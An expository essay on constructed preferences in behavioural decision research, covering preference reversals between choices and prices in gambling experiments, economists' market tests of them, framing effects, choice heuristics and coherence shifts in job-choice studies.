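# Constructed preferences and how examples help people state them

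## What it means to construct a preference

A constructed preference is one that a person puts together while deliberating or answering a question, partly from cues in the situation. Its opposite is a latent preference, which the person holds before anyone asks and only has to report. In *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) count construction among the main themes of three decades of behavioural decision research, the branch of psychology that studies how people judge and choose. The idea matters to anyone who has to act on other people's wants, such as a doctor who asks a patient to pick a treatment or an economist who puts a money value on a wetland.

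A woman looking for a flat tells the letting agent she wants two bedrooms, a rent below £1,200 and a short walk to the station. He shows her a flat with all of that, and she turns it down within a minute because the living room looks onto a brick wall. She had not mentioned light before, but from then on she asks about it before anything else.

The agent has learned something about the client, but can't tell from her remark how she came to want light. She may have wanted it all along and forgotten to mention it. She may never have thought about light, but would have minded any dark room once she stood in one. Or she may have focused on light only because the wall was the most striking thing in view that day, in which case a flat above a noisy bar would have led her to insist on quiet and put up with the dark.

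### Preferences and utility functions

An option is anything a person could choose, here a flat. An attribute is a feature on which options differ, such as rent or light. A preference ranks one option above another, or one value of an attribute above another (bright over dark). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that each belongs to a person and compares one thing with another. By this definition, "I like light" is not a preference until we know what the speaker likes less than light. Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to express a preference. The agent can ask the woman to choose between two flats, to name the highest rent she would pay for each, to rate them out of ten, or to criticise the one she has just seen.

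A person can rank options on single attributes without being able to rank them overall. A woman choosing a flat may be sure that she prefers a bright flat to a dark one and a short walk to the station to a long one, yet have no view on whether a bright flat far from the station is better than a dark one next to it.

Decision theorists usually require a ranking to meet two conditions. In the notation for these conditions, A ≽ B means that the person considers A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means that they consider A better, and A ∼ B means that they consider the two equally good.

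- Completeness: for every pair of options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both, which is indifference).
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Completeness allows a person to be indifferent between two options, but not to lack a ranking of them. If the woman is indifferent between flats A and B, then £10 off the rent of A should make her prefer A, because she prefers the cheaper A to the original A, which she likes exactly as much as B, and preferences are transitive. If she has no ranking of the two flats, £10 off may well leave her still unable to rank them.

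The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. Starting with A, she pays for C, pays again for B, pays a third time for A, and is back where she began, thirty cents poorer. (The argument assumes that she will always pay something for the next swap, however many she has already made. That is an assumption about how she trades stamps against money, and one can dispute it.)

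If a person's preferences over a finite number of options are complete and transitive, a utility function u can represent them. It assigns each option a number so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when A ≻ B. One such function sets u(A) to the number of options that A is at least as good as, counting A itself. If A ≻ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as. A's count also includes A, which B's does not, so A gets the higher number. Tied options get equal counts, and completeness guarantees that every pair is either tied or strictly ranked. The numbers represent only the order of the options, so 1, 50 and 51 would represent the same preferences as 1, 2 and 3.

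### Why the wording and the method must not matter

All of that assumed a single relation ≽. In practice, an investigator has only a person's answers to questions, and has to assume that the answers do not depend on how the questions are asked. Slovic's article *The Construction of Preference* (1995) divides this assumption into two. Description invariance requires a person to rank the options the same way under equivalent descriptions of them, and procedure invariance requires the same ranking under equivalent ways of asking. Slovic writes that without both, a person's preferences cannot be represented as maximising utility.

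Procedure invariance has to hold if a single utility function is to describe someone's preferences. Suppose a woman is offered two flats at the same rent. She chooses A, but when the agent asks for the most she would pay for each, she names a higher figure for B. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Her choice requires u(A) > u(B) and her prices require u(B) > u(A), so no utility function u can satisfy both. An economist could fit one function to her choices and another to her prices, and each ranking might be complete and transitive. But then which flat she prefers would depend on how she was asked, and a third way of asking could give either answer.

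In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) compare eliciting preferences with physical measurement. We can find the heavier of two objects by placing them on opposite pans of a balance or by weighing each separately, and we expect both methods to give the same answer. According to classical theory, each person likewise has a well-defined preference order that every sound method of elicitation will reveal.

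Description invariance is even more basic to the theory. The agent could tell the woman that 90 of every 100 tenants in a building renew their lease, or that 10 of every 100 leave. If she ranks A above B after the first description and B above A after the second, the contradiction in u is the same as before. Defining u over descriptions instead of flats would avoid the contradiction, but u would then score sentences, and the agent wants to know which flat would suit her. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) observe in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that theorists tend to assume the principle tacitly instead of listing it as a testable axiom. For example, representing a gamble as a random variable already treats all wordings of that gamble as equivalent, before any axiom is introduced.

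Tversky and Kahneman count two descriptions as equivalent if the chooser would, on reflection, see them as the same problem. That seems right, though people can disagree about whether a given pair qualifies. A wary tenant might take "10 leave" as a hint that the agent knows something about the building, in which case the two sentences have given her different information.

An earlier article by the same pair, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, compares different descriptions of a choice to different vantage points. Which of two neighbouring mountains looks taller should not change when the walker moves. But mountains have heights, just as the objects on the balance have weights, and whether preferences have a comparable property is a separate question.

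### Three umpires

Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler posed that question in 1990 through a baseball story, which Slovic puts at the start of his article. Three umpires discuss how they call pitches. One says he calls them as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

Tversky and Thaler thought the research favoured the view that people commonly construct their values in the course of being asked about them. On a second view, values already exist, like body temperature, and people perceive and report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. On a third, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table.

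How a questioner should ask depends on which of these views is right. If people know what they want the way they know the multiplication table, asking once is enough. If their wants are like body temperature, which exists but is measured imperfectly, it makes sense to ask in several ways and correct for the bias in each. If people form their preferences when asked, the questioner helps shape the answer. *Knowing What You Want* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1988) argues that procedures researchers had treated as neutral tools may strongly shape the values people express.

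Even a constructed preference is based on something that already exists, such as a person's basic values, and these can be quite settled. Some construction seems unavoidable. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, 2006) argues that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to work out specific preferences from more basic values. For example, flats that differ on ten attributes, with five levels of each, come in nearly ten million kinds. That makes about 48 trillion pairs, far too many for anyone to have a ready-made preference about each.

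A defender of the classical theory can reply that nobody has to memorise every comparison, just as people can multiply without having memorised every product. With fifty numbers, one for each level of each attribute, the woman could settle any of those comparisons by adding up the numbers for each flat, provided the attributes do not interact (light must be worth as much in a cheap flat as in an expensive one). The disagreement is therefore about whether she has the fifty numbers before she needs them. The philosopher Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that people assign precise weights to their reasons when they decide, rather than discovering them.

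Some economists would reject the whole dispute. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without any reference to mental states. If we take that proposal strictly, it makes little sense to ask whether a preference existed before the choice. But the rival accounts of the woman and her flat also differ on what she would have said if the agent had asked again, asked differently or shown her something else, and even a strict behaviourist can take an interest in that.

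### Three conditions that look alike from outside

If her preference was latent, she already preferred bright rooms to dark ones when she walked into the agent's office, but didn't say so because nobody asked or because it seemed too obvious.

Suppose instead that she had no ranking of bright and dark rooms, but was disposed to form much the same one after standing in any dark room. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson calls such largely settled dispositions inherent preferences. In *Unstable values in lifesaving decisions* (2011), Dickert and Slovic make the related point that preferences are often constructed but also express a person's inherent values.

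Or suppose she had no preference, nor even a leaning towards either answer. People often answer anyway because they were asked, and they base their answer on whatever is available at the moment. Survey researchers call these cases non-attitudes.

The encyclopedia helps distinguish these cases by sorting gaps in a ranking into those that can close in exactly one way, in several ways, or not at all. With a latent preference, the gap is only apparent, and a little introspection closes it. A firm disposition also closes the gap in one way, but the person has to meet the option first. If the person has neither, then either several answers are open and circumstances determine which one the person gives, or no answer comes. For example, someone may be unable to say whether they would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

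The three conditions predict different things.

| Condition | The same question again | An equivalent rewording | A new option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent preference | The answer stays the same, apart from slips | The ranking stays the same | It takes its place in the ranking, and the old options keep their order |
| Disposition | Answers waver until the person has met such an option, then settle | Wording sways the answers before that meeting and has little hold after it | It may bring out a preference the person has never voiced, and the same one whatever they saw earlier |
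| No preference | Answers drift, unless the person remembers the first and repeats it | The ranking follows the wording | The response depends on what stands next to it and on what the person saw first |

Repetition is the weakest of these tests. A woman who came to insist on light because one home she viewed happened to face a brick wall may keep giving the same answer for years, as steadily as if she had always wanted it. A real latent preference can also change between two interviews. To tell a latent preference from one formed by accident, the agent would need to know what she would have said after a different first viewing, but she can have only one. Researchers get round this by showing different things first to different people and comparing the groups.

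Changes in people's answers when a question is reworded are stronger evidence that preferences are constructed, but they can also be explained by latent preferences. A question may distort people's reports of preferences they already have, just as a faulty thermometer may consistently give too high a reading of a patient's actual temperature. A doctor can check the thermometer against a better one, but preferences can only be checked with another elicitation procedure, which may also distort the answers. People's feeling that they recognize their preferences when they see them doesn't provide a standard either. A failure of invariance, in which equivalent wordings produce different answers, therefore refutes the view that people read their existing values without error, but it is weaker evidence against the view that they read them badly.

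New options raise a different problem, because people learn from what they are offered. In the encyclopedia's example, a guest would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home. On his next visit, the friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he leaves. He now prefers going home because he has learned something about his host, so the reversal doesn't show that he had no preference before. Similarly, the woman may see a bright flat at £1,600, realise how much bright flats cost in that part of town, and stop asking for one, though her tastes haven't changed.

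The agent can seldom tell which condition he is dealing with, so a term that covers all of them is useful. A hidden preference is one that affects the choice but that the person has not stated, whether or not it is already formed. The woman had a hidden preference for light if light was going to affect which flat she took but was missing from the agent's list. The term leaves open whether she brought the preference with her, was disposed to form it, or made it up on the spot in front of the wall. The agent may not need to know which of these happened to find her a flat. But if he decided which flat she saw first, she does need to know, because his decision may have shaped her preference.

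## How the way of asking reverses a preference

Psychologists have tested procedure invariance mostly with bets. A simple bet has only three attributes (the chance of winning, the amount to win and the amount to lose), whereas a flat has dozens, some hard to put into words. An experimenter can also play the bet on the spot and pay the winnings, which gives people a reason to answer carefully.

### Two bets in a Las Vegas casino

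In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973), Lichtenstein and Slovic describe an experiment that they ran with gamblers at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. The gamblers used chips worth 25 cents each, and one typical pair of bets was this:

- The likely bet: an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
- The long shot: a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

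The expected value of a bet is its average result per play over a very large number of plays. It equals the sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

- Likely bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9 chips
- Long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 158/12 − 50/12 = 9 chips

So neither bet is better on average. A cautious person may take the first and someone who wants a big win may take the second, and neither is making a mistake.

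Each gambler first chose one of the two bets and later named a minimum selling price for each bet, the smallest sum for which they would give up the right to play it. According to Slovic, the gamblers chose the two bets about equally often but priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the likely bet, 87% asked more for the long shot. Because these percentages are almost the same, knowing which bet a gambler had chosen barely helped predict which one they would price higher.

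Lichtenstein and Slovic had already predicted the effect and found it in the laboratory. Earlier work had shown them that people's choices between bets depended mainly on the probabilities, while their prices depended mainly on the sums of money. It should therefore be possible to build pairs of bets in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they first tested this on 173 students with imaginary bets. 127 students reversed every time they had the chance: whenever they chose the likely bet of a pair, they later put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. The students were not indifferent between the bets, since they rated their preferences as just as strong when they reversed as when they didn't.

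Careless answers alone could not have produced this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this by assuming that each student truly preferred the likely bet with probability p, and made slips in choosing with probability r and in pricing with probability s. Each experiment gave three independent proportions, enough to solve for p, r and s. The solutions required p(1 − p) to be between 0.27 and 0.32, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, the value it reaches when p is one half. If p were one half, slips would produce the two kinds of reversal equally often. In the first experiment, however, 42.5% of all answers combined a choice of the likely bet with a higher price for the long shot, and only 3.1% did the opposite.

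A third experiment made it easier for people to be consistent. Fourteen students played for real money on a roulette wheel. They went through all the choices and prices three times, and before each final answer the experimenter reminded them of their first two. Once a student had priced a bet, the wheel produced a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the student sold the bet and received the offer; otherwise the student played. Students could gain nothing by misstating their price, since too high a price risked losing a sale they wanted and too low a price risked forcing one they didn't. Even so, six of the fourteen reversed every time they chose the likely bet, and five more did so some of the time.

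### Draining money from someone who reverses

Suppose a woman chooses the likely bet but values the long shot at 20 chips and the likely bet at 8. An experimenter who owns both bets can proceed as follows.

1. He sells her the long shot for 20 chips, which is what she says it is worth.
2. He offers to swap it for the likely bet. She would rather play that one, so she accepts.
3. He buys the likely bet back for 8 chips, which is what she says that one is worth.

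He now owns both bets again and has 12 of her chips, all without anyone spinning a wheel, and he can start over. This is a money pump like the one that cost the stamp collector thirty cents, except that here the cycle comes from combining her choices with her prices.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explained this game to some of the students in the third experiment. They interviewed the eleven who had reversed and pressed them to change their answers. Six did so after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about the money pump. Two refused and maintained that both answers reflected their true feelings. One student conceded that he used two models, one for choosing and one for pricing, but thought that for betting "they're sound enough".

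The pump is most likely to fail at its first step, because people tend to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. A woman who would not sell the long shot for less than 20 chips might refuse to buy it for 20. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 66 students for buying prices instead, they found fewer reversals, although 46 of the 66 still made the predicted kind at a higher rate than the opposite kind. The pump would therefore work on fewer people than one would expect from the selling prices.

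### Economists try to remove the effect

If people's choices and prices disagree, economists cannot treat either as a report of what people want. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the problem did not extend to their field. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed thirteen objections and possible artefacts. Participants might have lacked an incentive to think, inflated their selling prices to bargain, or picked a bet at random because the experimenter didn't let them say they were indifferent. They might even have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott designed their experiments around these objections, and to their surprise the reversals remained.

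Slovic recounts that the economists Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel increased the payoffs in 1982 and still found a substantial share of reversals. In the same year, another economist, Robert Reilly, put the money on a desk in front of each participant and made the possible losses larger. Reversals became somewhat less frequent but persisted. They are therefore hard to blame on low motivation or poor instructions, at least when people answer only once or a few times.

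Markets seemed likely to reduce these reversals, because traders repeat their decisions and see the results. In a 1990 experiment by Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu, anyone whose choices and prices disagreed had to go through a losing cycle of trades, called a money pump. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that these participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and did the same with new bets. So people can become consistent when inconsistency loses them money within minutes, without necessarily discovering what they wanted all along. In related experiments that Loomes and colleagues describe, merely explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples had a similar effect. People who had been through a pump also put lower values on unlikely prizes in other settings afterward,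 so they may simply have learned to distrust long shots.

Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, removed the forced losses and used a second-price selling auction, in which the person who asks the least sells at the second-lowest asking price. The usual reversals appeared in the first round. By the fifth, participants' asking prices generally agreed with their choices, and the predicted reversals were no longer more common than the opposite kind. The fifth-round results were different when individuals priced bets outside a market. An economist who believes in latent preferences can take this as a sign that people have proper preferences and that a market gives them the practice they need to express them.

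Loomes and colleagues suggest another way the auction could produce this result. In a second-price selling auction, the market price comes from the low end of what people ask. If participants are unsure what a bet is worth to them, they may move their asking prices towards the last market price they saw. Their prices for the long shot can fall further, because its large prize makes a wide range of values plausible. Reversals would then become rarer even if participants had learned nothing about their own preferences.

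To remove the downward pull, researchers set the price at the group's median ask or bid. They gave 175 students two bets, a 19% chance of £18 and an 81% chance of £4, and ran six rounds of each auction before asking the students to choose between the bets.

| Price used | Round | Chose likely bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced likely bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | 1 | 49 | 10 |
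| Selling | 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying | 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying | 6 | 41 | 12 |

With selling prices, the imbalance shrank, but total reversals rose slightly, from 59 to 61. Almost nothing changed with buying prices. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed over the same six rounds, so the auctions did have some influence on the participants.

Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found little evidence that people follow the market price and strong evidence that they lower their bids after a bad result. In their experiments, a moderate amount of market experience removed the usual reversal, but more experience produced the opposite one, in which people choose the long shot and put the higher price on the likely bet. This makes it harder to argue that the consistent stage reveals people's true preferences, since the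 consistency did not last.

### Intransitive or mispriced?

A preference reversal can come about in two ways. Write C(likely) and C(long) for the prices a person names. If the prices are accurate, she is indifferent between each bet and its price, and her answers form a circle:

C(likely) ∼ likely bet ≻ long shot ∼ C(long) ≻ C(likely)

The last step holds because C(long) is the larger sum of money. In this case her preferences are intransitive, but procedure invariance holds. Alternatively, her prices may not match her choices. She may overprice the long shot, setting its price above the sum she would take in its place, or underprice the likely bet. Several theorists had proposed theories of the first kind, which give up transitivity but keep a single preference relation for both choices and prices. If they were right, the way of asking would not cause the reversal.

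Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the two explanations by adding a third option, a fixed sum of cash X. Participants chose between the bets, priced them, and also chose between X and each bet. The researchers then analyzed the reversals in which X fell between the two prices. For the woman above, who priced the likely bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 20, X could be 14.

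By her prices, she should take the long shot over 14 chips, and 14 chips over the likely bet. If she does both, her choices agree with her prices, and since she also chose the likely bet over the long shot, her choices themselves go round in a circle. But she may take the 14 chips over the long shot. Then she has put a price of 20 on something that she gives up for 14, and she has overpriced it. The four possible results are these:

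| Long shot or X? | Likely bet or X? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | X | Intransitive choices |
| X | X | She overprices the long shot |
| Long shot | Likely bet | She underprices the likely bet |
| X | Likely bet | She does both |

Between 40% and 50% of responses were reversals, the usual rate. Only 10% of those reversals were intransitive, and the other 90% were failures of procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two thirds of the reversals. This is strong evidence against explaining reversals by intransitive preferences, because the test could detect such preferences.

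"Overpricing" here means only that the person sets a higher price than her own choices imply. As Slovic notes, using the term doesn't mean that her choice is her true preference and her price is an error. One could equally say that she "underchooses" the long shot.

### Why prices follow the money and choices follow the odds

In the explanation that Slovic, Griffin and Tversky call scale compatibility, an attribute gets more weight when its units match those of the answer. A price and a prize are both sums of money, so someone naming a price in chips can start from the 79-chip prize and work down, but has to convert a probability into chips before it can affect the price. Asking for a price also draws attention to the money.

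Students in the 1971 experiments described shortcuts of this sort. Some took the amount to win and subtracted a constant. Others multiplied the amount to win by the chance of winning and ignored the possible loss. For the Las Vegas bets, the second shortcut gives 79 × 2/12, or about 13 chips, for the long shot and 12 × 11/12, or 11 chips, for the likely bet, even though the two bets have the same expected value.

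The second of those experiments, with 49 pairs of bets, shows that different attributes influenced the students' bids and choices. As the prize of the long shot grew relative to that of the likely bet, more students gave the long shot the higher bid (a correlation of 0.55), but the number who chose it hardly changed. When the possible loss on the long shot was larger, more students chose the likely bet (0.82), but there was no such effect on their bids. Later, David Schkade and Eric Johnson used a computer to record how long participants looked at each piece of information. Participants who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while the others showed little difference.

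If matching units cause reversals, prizes that aren't money should produce fewer of them. Slovic and his co-workers compared bets for cash with bets for things like a week's pass to the local cinemas or a dinner for two. Reversals fell from 41% with cash to 24% with the other prizes. Compatibility explains a good part of the effect, but something else must cause the remaining 24%.

The explanation also applies to choices that involve no risk. Tversky and colleagues offered participants $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When asked to choose, 74% took the earlier payment. When asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept in place of each payment, 75% put a higher price on the later, larger one. More than half of the participants reversed their preference between the two tasks.

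Choices have their own bias, toward the more important attribute. In a 1975 study, Slovic asked people to adjust pairs of options, such as two typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until both were equally good. In a later session, they chose between the options they had matched. If the matches were right, their choices should have split evenly, but most people took the option that was better on the attribute that mattered more to them.

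*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988) turned this into a general hypothesis called the prominence effect, which holds that the most important attribute counts for more when people choose than when they match. In one of its problems, road safety programme X would save more lives than programme Y but cost more per life saved. When respondents chose between the two, 67% took X.

Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Each answer implies a choice between the original programmes. For example, if the cost of X is missing and a respondent writes $40 million, she finds X at that cost exactly as good as Y. X actually costs $55 million, so she should prefer Y. By this reasoning, only 4% of respondents favoured X.

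A plausible explanation for the gap between 67% and 4% is that people who have to choose can take X because lives matter more than money. That reason is quick and easy to defend, and it doesn't require an exchange rate between lives and dollars, which people need to fill in a blank. When people choose between bets, they may give the chance of winning the same priority, which would explain why they choose the bet they're more likely to win and why some reversals remain when the prizes aren't money. The same two effects can also make people's choices about public goods such as clean air inconsistent with the prices they put on them.

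### Changing only the words

Unlike these experiments, which change the task, framing experiments keep the task and change only how the options are described. The best-known one comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, in which Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose to save 200 for certain. A second group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a programme with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% took the gamble.

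The two problems have the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Because each student saw only one version, the experiment can't show which individuals would have switched, but the two groups' answers differ far too much to be explained by chance. A stronger objection is that "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean that at least 200 will live. Like the wary tenant, they would be reacting to different information.

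More recent work has reversed preferences without changing the wording or the task. One way to find out what a bet is worth to someone is to offer a list of guaranteed sums and see which ones they would take instead. *How false feedback influences decision‐makers' risk preferences* (Kusev, 2022) describes a 2020 experiment that spaced these sums either evenly or logarithmically around the bet's expected value. Changing the spacing reversed people's preferences between the bet and a guaranteed sum.

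### What a reversal rules out

In nine out of ten reversals in the 1990 experiment, the participant's choices among the likely bet, the long shot and the cash were transitive. Each way of asking produced an orderly ranking, but the two rankings disagreed. This suggests a less drastic conclusion than the one Grether and Plott feared, that their results left "no optimization principles of any sort" behind even simple choices.

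So one ranking may still be genuine and the other distorted. Prices seem more distorted than choices, because most of the disagreement between the two comes from high prices for the long shot. But Slovic's typists and the road safety programmes show that choices are also biased, towards whichever attribute seems most important. An investigator who uses only one procedure would never notice its bias, and cannot assume that it reveals a single ranking that any other sound procedure would also give.

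People still bring something stable to the question. The gamblers' reversals went one way more often than the other, whereas random answers would have produced both kinds equally often. Nearly everyone prefers better odds to worse ones and a bigger prize to a smaller one, however the experimenter asks. Reversals arise when one bet has the better odds and the other has the bigger prize, so that a person has to decide how much extra prize money makes up for worse odds.

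## How people build preferences and which ones last

Few people already know how much smaller a prize they would accept for better odds of winning, or how much more rent they would pay for a brighter apartment. Psychologists have described several ways people choose without knowing such trade-offs or work them out on the spot, and have studied how well the resulting preferences last over an hour or a week.

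### Rules that save effort

In *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), the psychologists Payne, Bettman and Johnson argue that people know several rules for choosing and switch between them according to how much effort each takes and how accurate it is likely to be.

Suppose a woman compares five flats on ten attributes. The thorough method is to give each attribute a weight, multiply each flat's score on the attribute by that weight, and add up the results. She has to read 50 entries, do 50 multiplications and 45 additions, and make four comparisons to find the highest total. The lexicographic rule is to take the flat that is best on her most important attribute. If no flats tie for best, she reads only five entries, makes four comparisons, and doesn't have to decide how much rent an extra window is worth.

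How much she loses by it depends on how much each attribute matters to her. Both rules will usually pick the same flat if light matters far more to her than anything else, but they will often pick different flats if all ten attributes matter about equally.

In a 1988 article, Payne, Bettman and Johnson simulated rules for making choices on a computer. Some shortcuts came close to the accuracy of the thorough method with much less work, but none did well in every kind of problem. When time was short, several shortcuts did better than the thorough method did when it had to stop partway. The researchers then asked people to choose between gambles on a computer that recorded which pieces of information they opened. With only 15 seconds per choice, people worked faster, looked at fewer items and tended to compare the gambles one attribute at a time.

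A tenant may rank the same flats one way when she is in a hurry and judges by light alone, and another way when she has a free evening and uses a weighted sum of their features. She may still have settled weights. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, point out that a person who does limited calculation could have a full list of utilities and retrieve only part of it. On that view, the tenant's hurry distorts her answer without changing her preferences.

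### Reasons for and against

People can also settle a choice by finding a good reason. The psychologist Eldar Shafir suggested in 1993 that people selecting an option look mainly for reasons to take it, while people rejecting one look for reasons to drop it. An option with striking merits and striking faults offers plenty of both, so it should do better against a middling option when people select than when they reject, as it did in Shafir's experiments.

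Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, ran a similar test with 204 students, who imagined that they had booked two beach holidays and could keep only one. The first destination had extreme features, including gorgeous beaches and very cold water, and the second was average in most respects. Some students circled the booking they would keep, and others circled the one they would cancel. Among students given no special preparation, 64% of those asked which booking to keep chose the average destination, but so did 56% of those asked which to cancel.

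This is a large effect, but it goes in the opposite direction from Shafir's. Douglas Wedell had proposed that people feel more committed when they select than when they reject, and that this commitment favours whichever option is slightly better overall. This would reconcile the two findings, because the better option was the average destination in Carlson and Bond's experiment and the extreme one in Shafir's. If Wedell is right, the search for pros and cons matters less than it first appeared.

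Other theorists, such as Henry Montgomery, think that people search for dominance. They look for a way of seeing the options in which one is at least as good as the other in every respect that matters, so that they don't have to make a trade-off. If neither option dominates at first, people can get closer to dominance by deciding that the faults of the leading option aren't so bad after all.

### Ratings that follow the choice

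In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) looked for this change directly. They asked 80 students to imagine that they were about to graduate and wanted a job in marketing. The students first rated possible job features, such as a cubicle or a long commute, from −5 (highly undesirable) to +5 (highly desirable). They also rated how important salary, holidays, commute and office were to them.

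After an unrelated task, the students read job offers from two department store chains. Splendor offered a private office and an 18-minute commute, but paid $600 less than the industry average of $40,000 and gave little holiday. Bonnie's Best paid $800 more than the average and gave more holiday, but offered a cubicle and a 40-minute commute. To sway the choice, the researchers told half the students that Splendor was in a lively part of town and Bonnie's Best in a dull industrial one, and told the other half the reverse. Most students chose the job in the lively area, 92% when it was at Splendor and 72% when it was at Bonnie's Best.

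The students then rated the same features again. Overall, those who chose Splendor now rated its features higher and those of Bonnie's Best lower than they had at the start, and those who chose Bonnie's Best shifted the other way. Simon and his co-authors call these changes coherence shifts. Good restaurants near the office are no reason to mind a cubicle less, so a student with fixed values for each feature should not have changed her ratings.

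The researchers explain the shifts by constraint satisfaction, a process in which the ratings of the features create a leaning towards one job and the leaning alters the ratings, until the two fit together. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the eight ratings together favour Splendor by 3 points, and the leaning moves each rating in Splendor's favour by 5% of the current lead. The eight moves together add 40% of the current lead to the original 3 points, so the lead grows to 4.2. Adding 40% of 4.2 to the original 3 gives 4.68, and the lead eventually settles at 5, because 5 = 3 + 0.4 × 5.

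A starting lead d grows to d/(1 − nk), where n is the number of ratings, k is the share of the lead by which each rating moves, and nk is less than 1. The student becomes more confident, but the job that led at the start still leads. A good location adds to one firm's lead, and the larger lead changes what she thinks of commutes and cubicles.

People might also adjust their ratings after a decision to justify it, as the theory of cognitive dissonance suggests. To separate the two explanations, the researchers told 80 other students to wait before deciding because a large corporation might buy one of the firms. The students rated the features while they waited and again after their final choice. The researchers multiplied desirability by importance to get a single score, with negative scores favouring Bonnie's Best. Among students who ended up choosing Bonnie's Best, the average score was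 −0.11 at the start, −0.23 while they waited and −0.27 after they chose. Among those who chose Splendor, it was 0.07, 0.08 and 0.11. The shift therefore came mostly before the decision among students who chose Bonnie's Best, but mostly after it among those who chose Splendor.

### What comes to mind first

Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, treat a preference as the product of a search through memory. Someone deciding what a mug is worth to her asks herself, usually without noticing, what is good about it and then what is bad about it. Recalling one set of answers makes it harder, for a while, to recall competing ones, just as a person who has recently moved may forget her new telephone number after hearing the old one. The question she asks first therefore gets the fuller answer, so the order of the questions affects how much she values the mug.

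Stephen Hoch tested this in the 1980s by asking people why they would buy a product and why they wouldn't. Half began with the reasons for buying and half with the reasons against. People gave more reasons in answer to whichever question came first. Those who began with the reasons for buying were more likely to predict that they would buy, even though everyone answered both questions.

Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan used the same idea in 2007 to explain why people who own a mug typically ask at least twice as much for it as non-owners would accept in place of it, a gap called the endowment effect. They found that owners and non-owners recalled different things about the mug and the money, and that what they recalled predicted the values they gave. The gap disappeared when the researchers reversed the order of the questions. Changing the order alone also produced a similar gap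 among people who didn't own a mug.

Economists more often attribute the endowment effect to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Ericson and Fuster, who reviewed the evidence, still regard this as the leading explanation. Another possibility is that owners don't want to sell below the market price and buyers don't want to pay more than the mug is worth to them. According to the research blog Data Colada, Weaver and Frederick repeatedly found no gap when people valued an item at what they thought was its market price. The experiment with the reversed questions is good evidence that recall affects prices, but it can't rule out loss aversion, since an owner who thinks first about what she could do with the money may also mind losing the mug less.

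### How long the result lasts

If every choice permanently changed how much people cared about salary or commuting, it would constrain their later choices. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) repeated the job experiment with 28 students. They asked for a third set of ratings a week later, telling the students that both firms had since moved out of state and that they had to keep looking for a job. The desirability ratings had shifted towards the chosen job at the time of the decision, but a week later they did not differ significantly from the initial ratings.

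The importance ratings returned less completely to their starting values. On a scale from 0 to 8, students at first gave the same average importance, 5.7, to the dimensions that favoured the job they later chose and to those that counted against it. When they chose, the averages were 5.9 and 4.57, and a week later they were 5.16 and 4.75. The difference therefore rose from zero to 1.33, then fell to 0.41. With so few students, the remaining 0.41 may well be chance, but part of the shift may also have lasted.

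A second experiment, with 82 students, shortened the delay and added a choice between another two jobs. Within about 15 minutes, ratings in three of the four groups of choosers no longer differed significantly from their starting level. The fourth and largest group, the students who chose Bonnie's Best, averaged −0.31 at the start and still averaged −1.19 after the delay. The researchers had no clear explanation, but suggested that these students may have thought harder about their choice because they had to accept a cubicle and a long commute for a higher salary.

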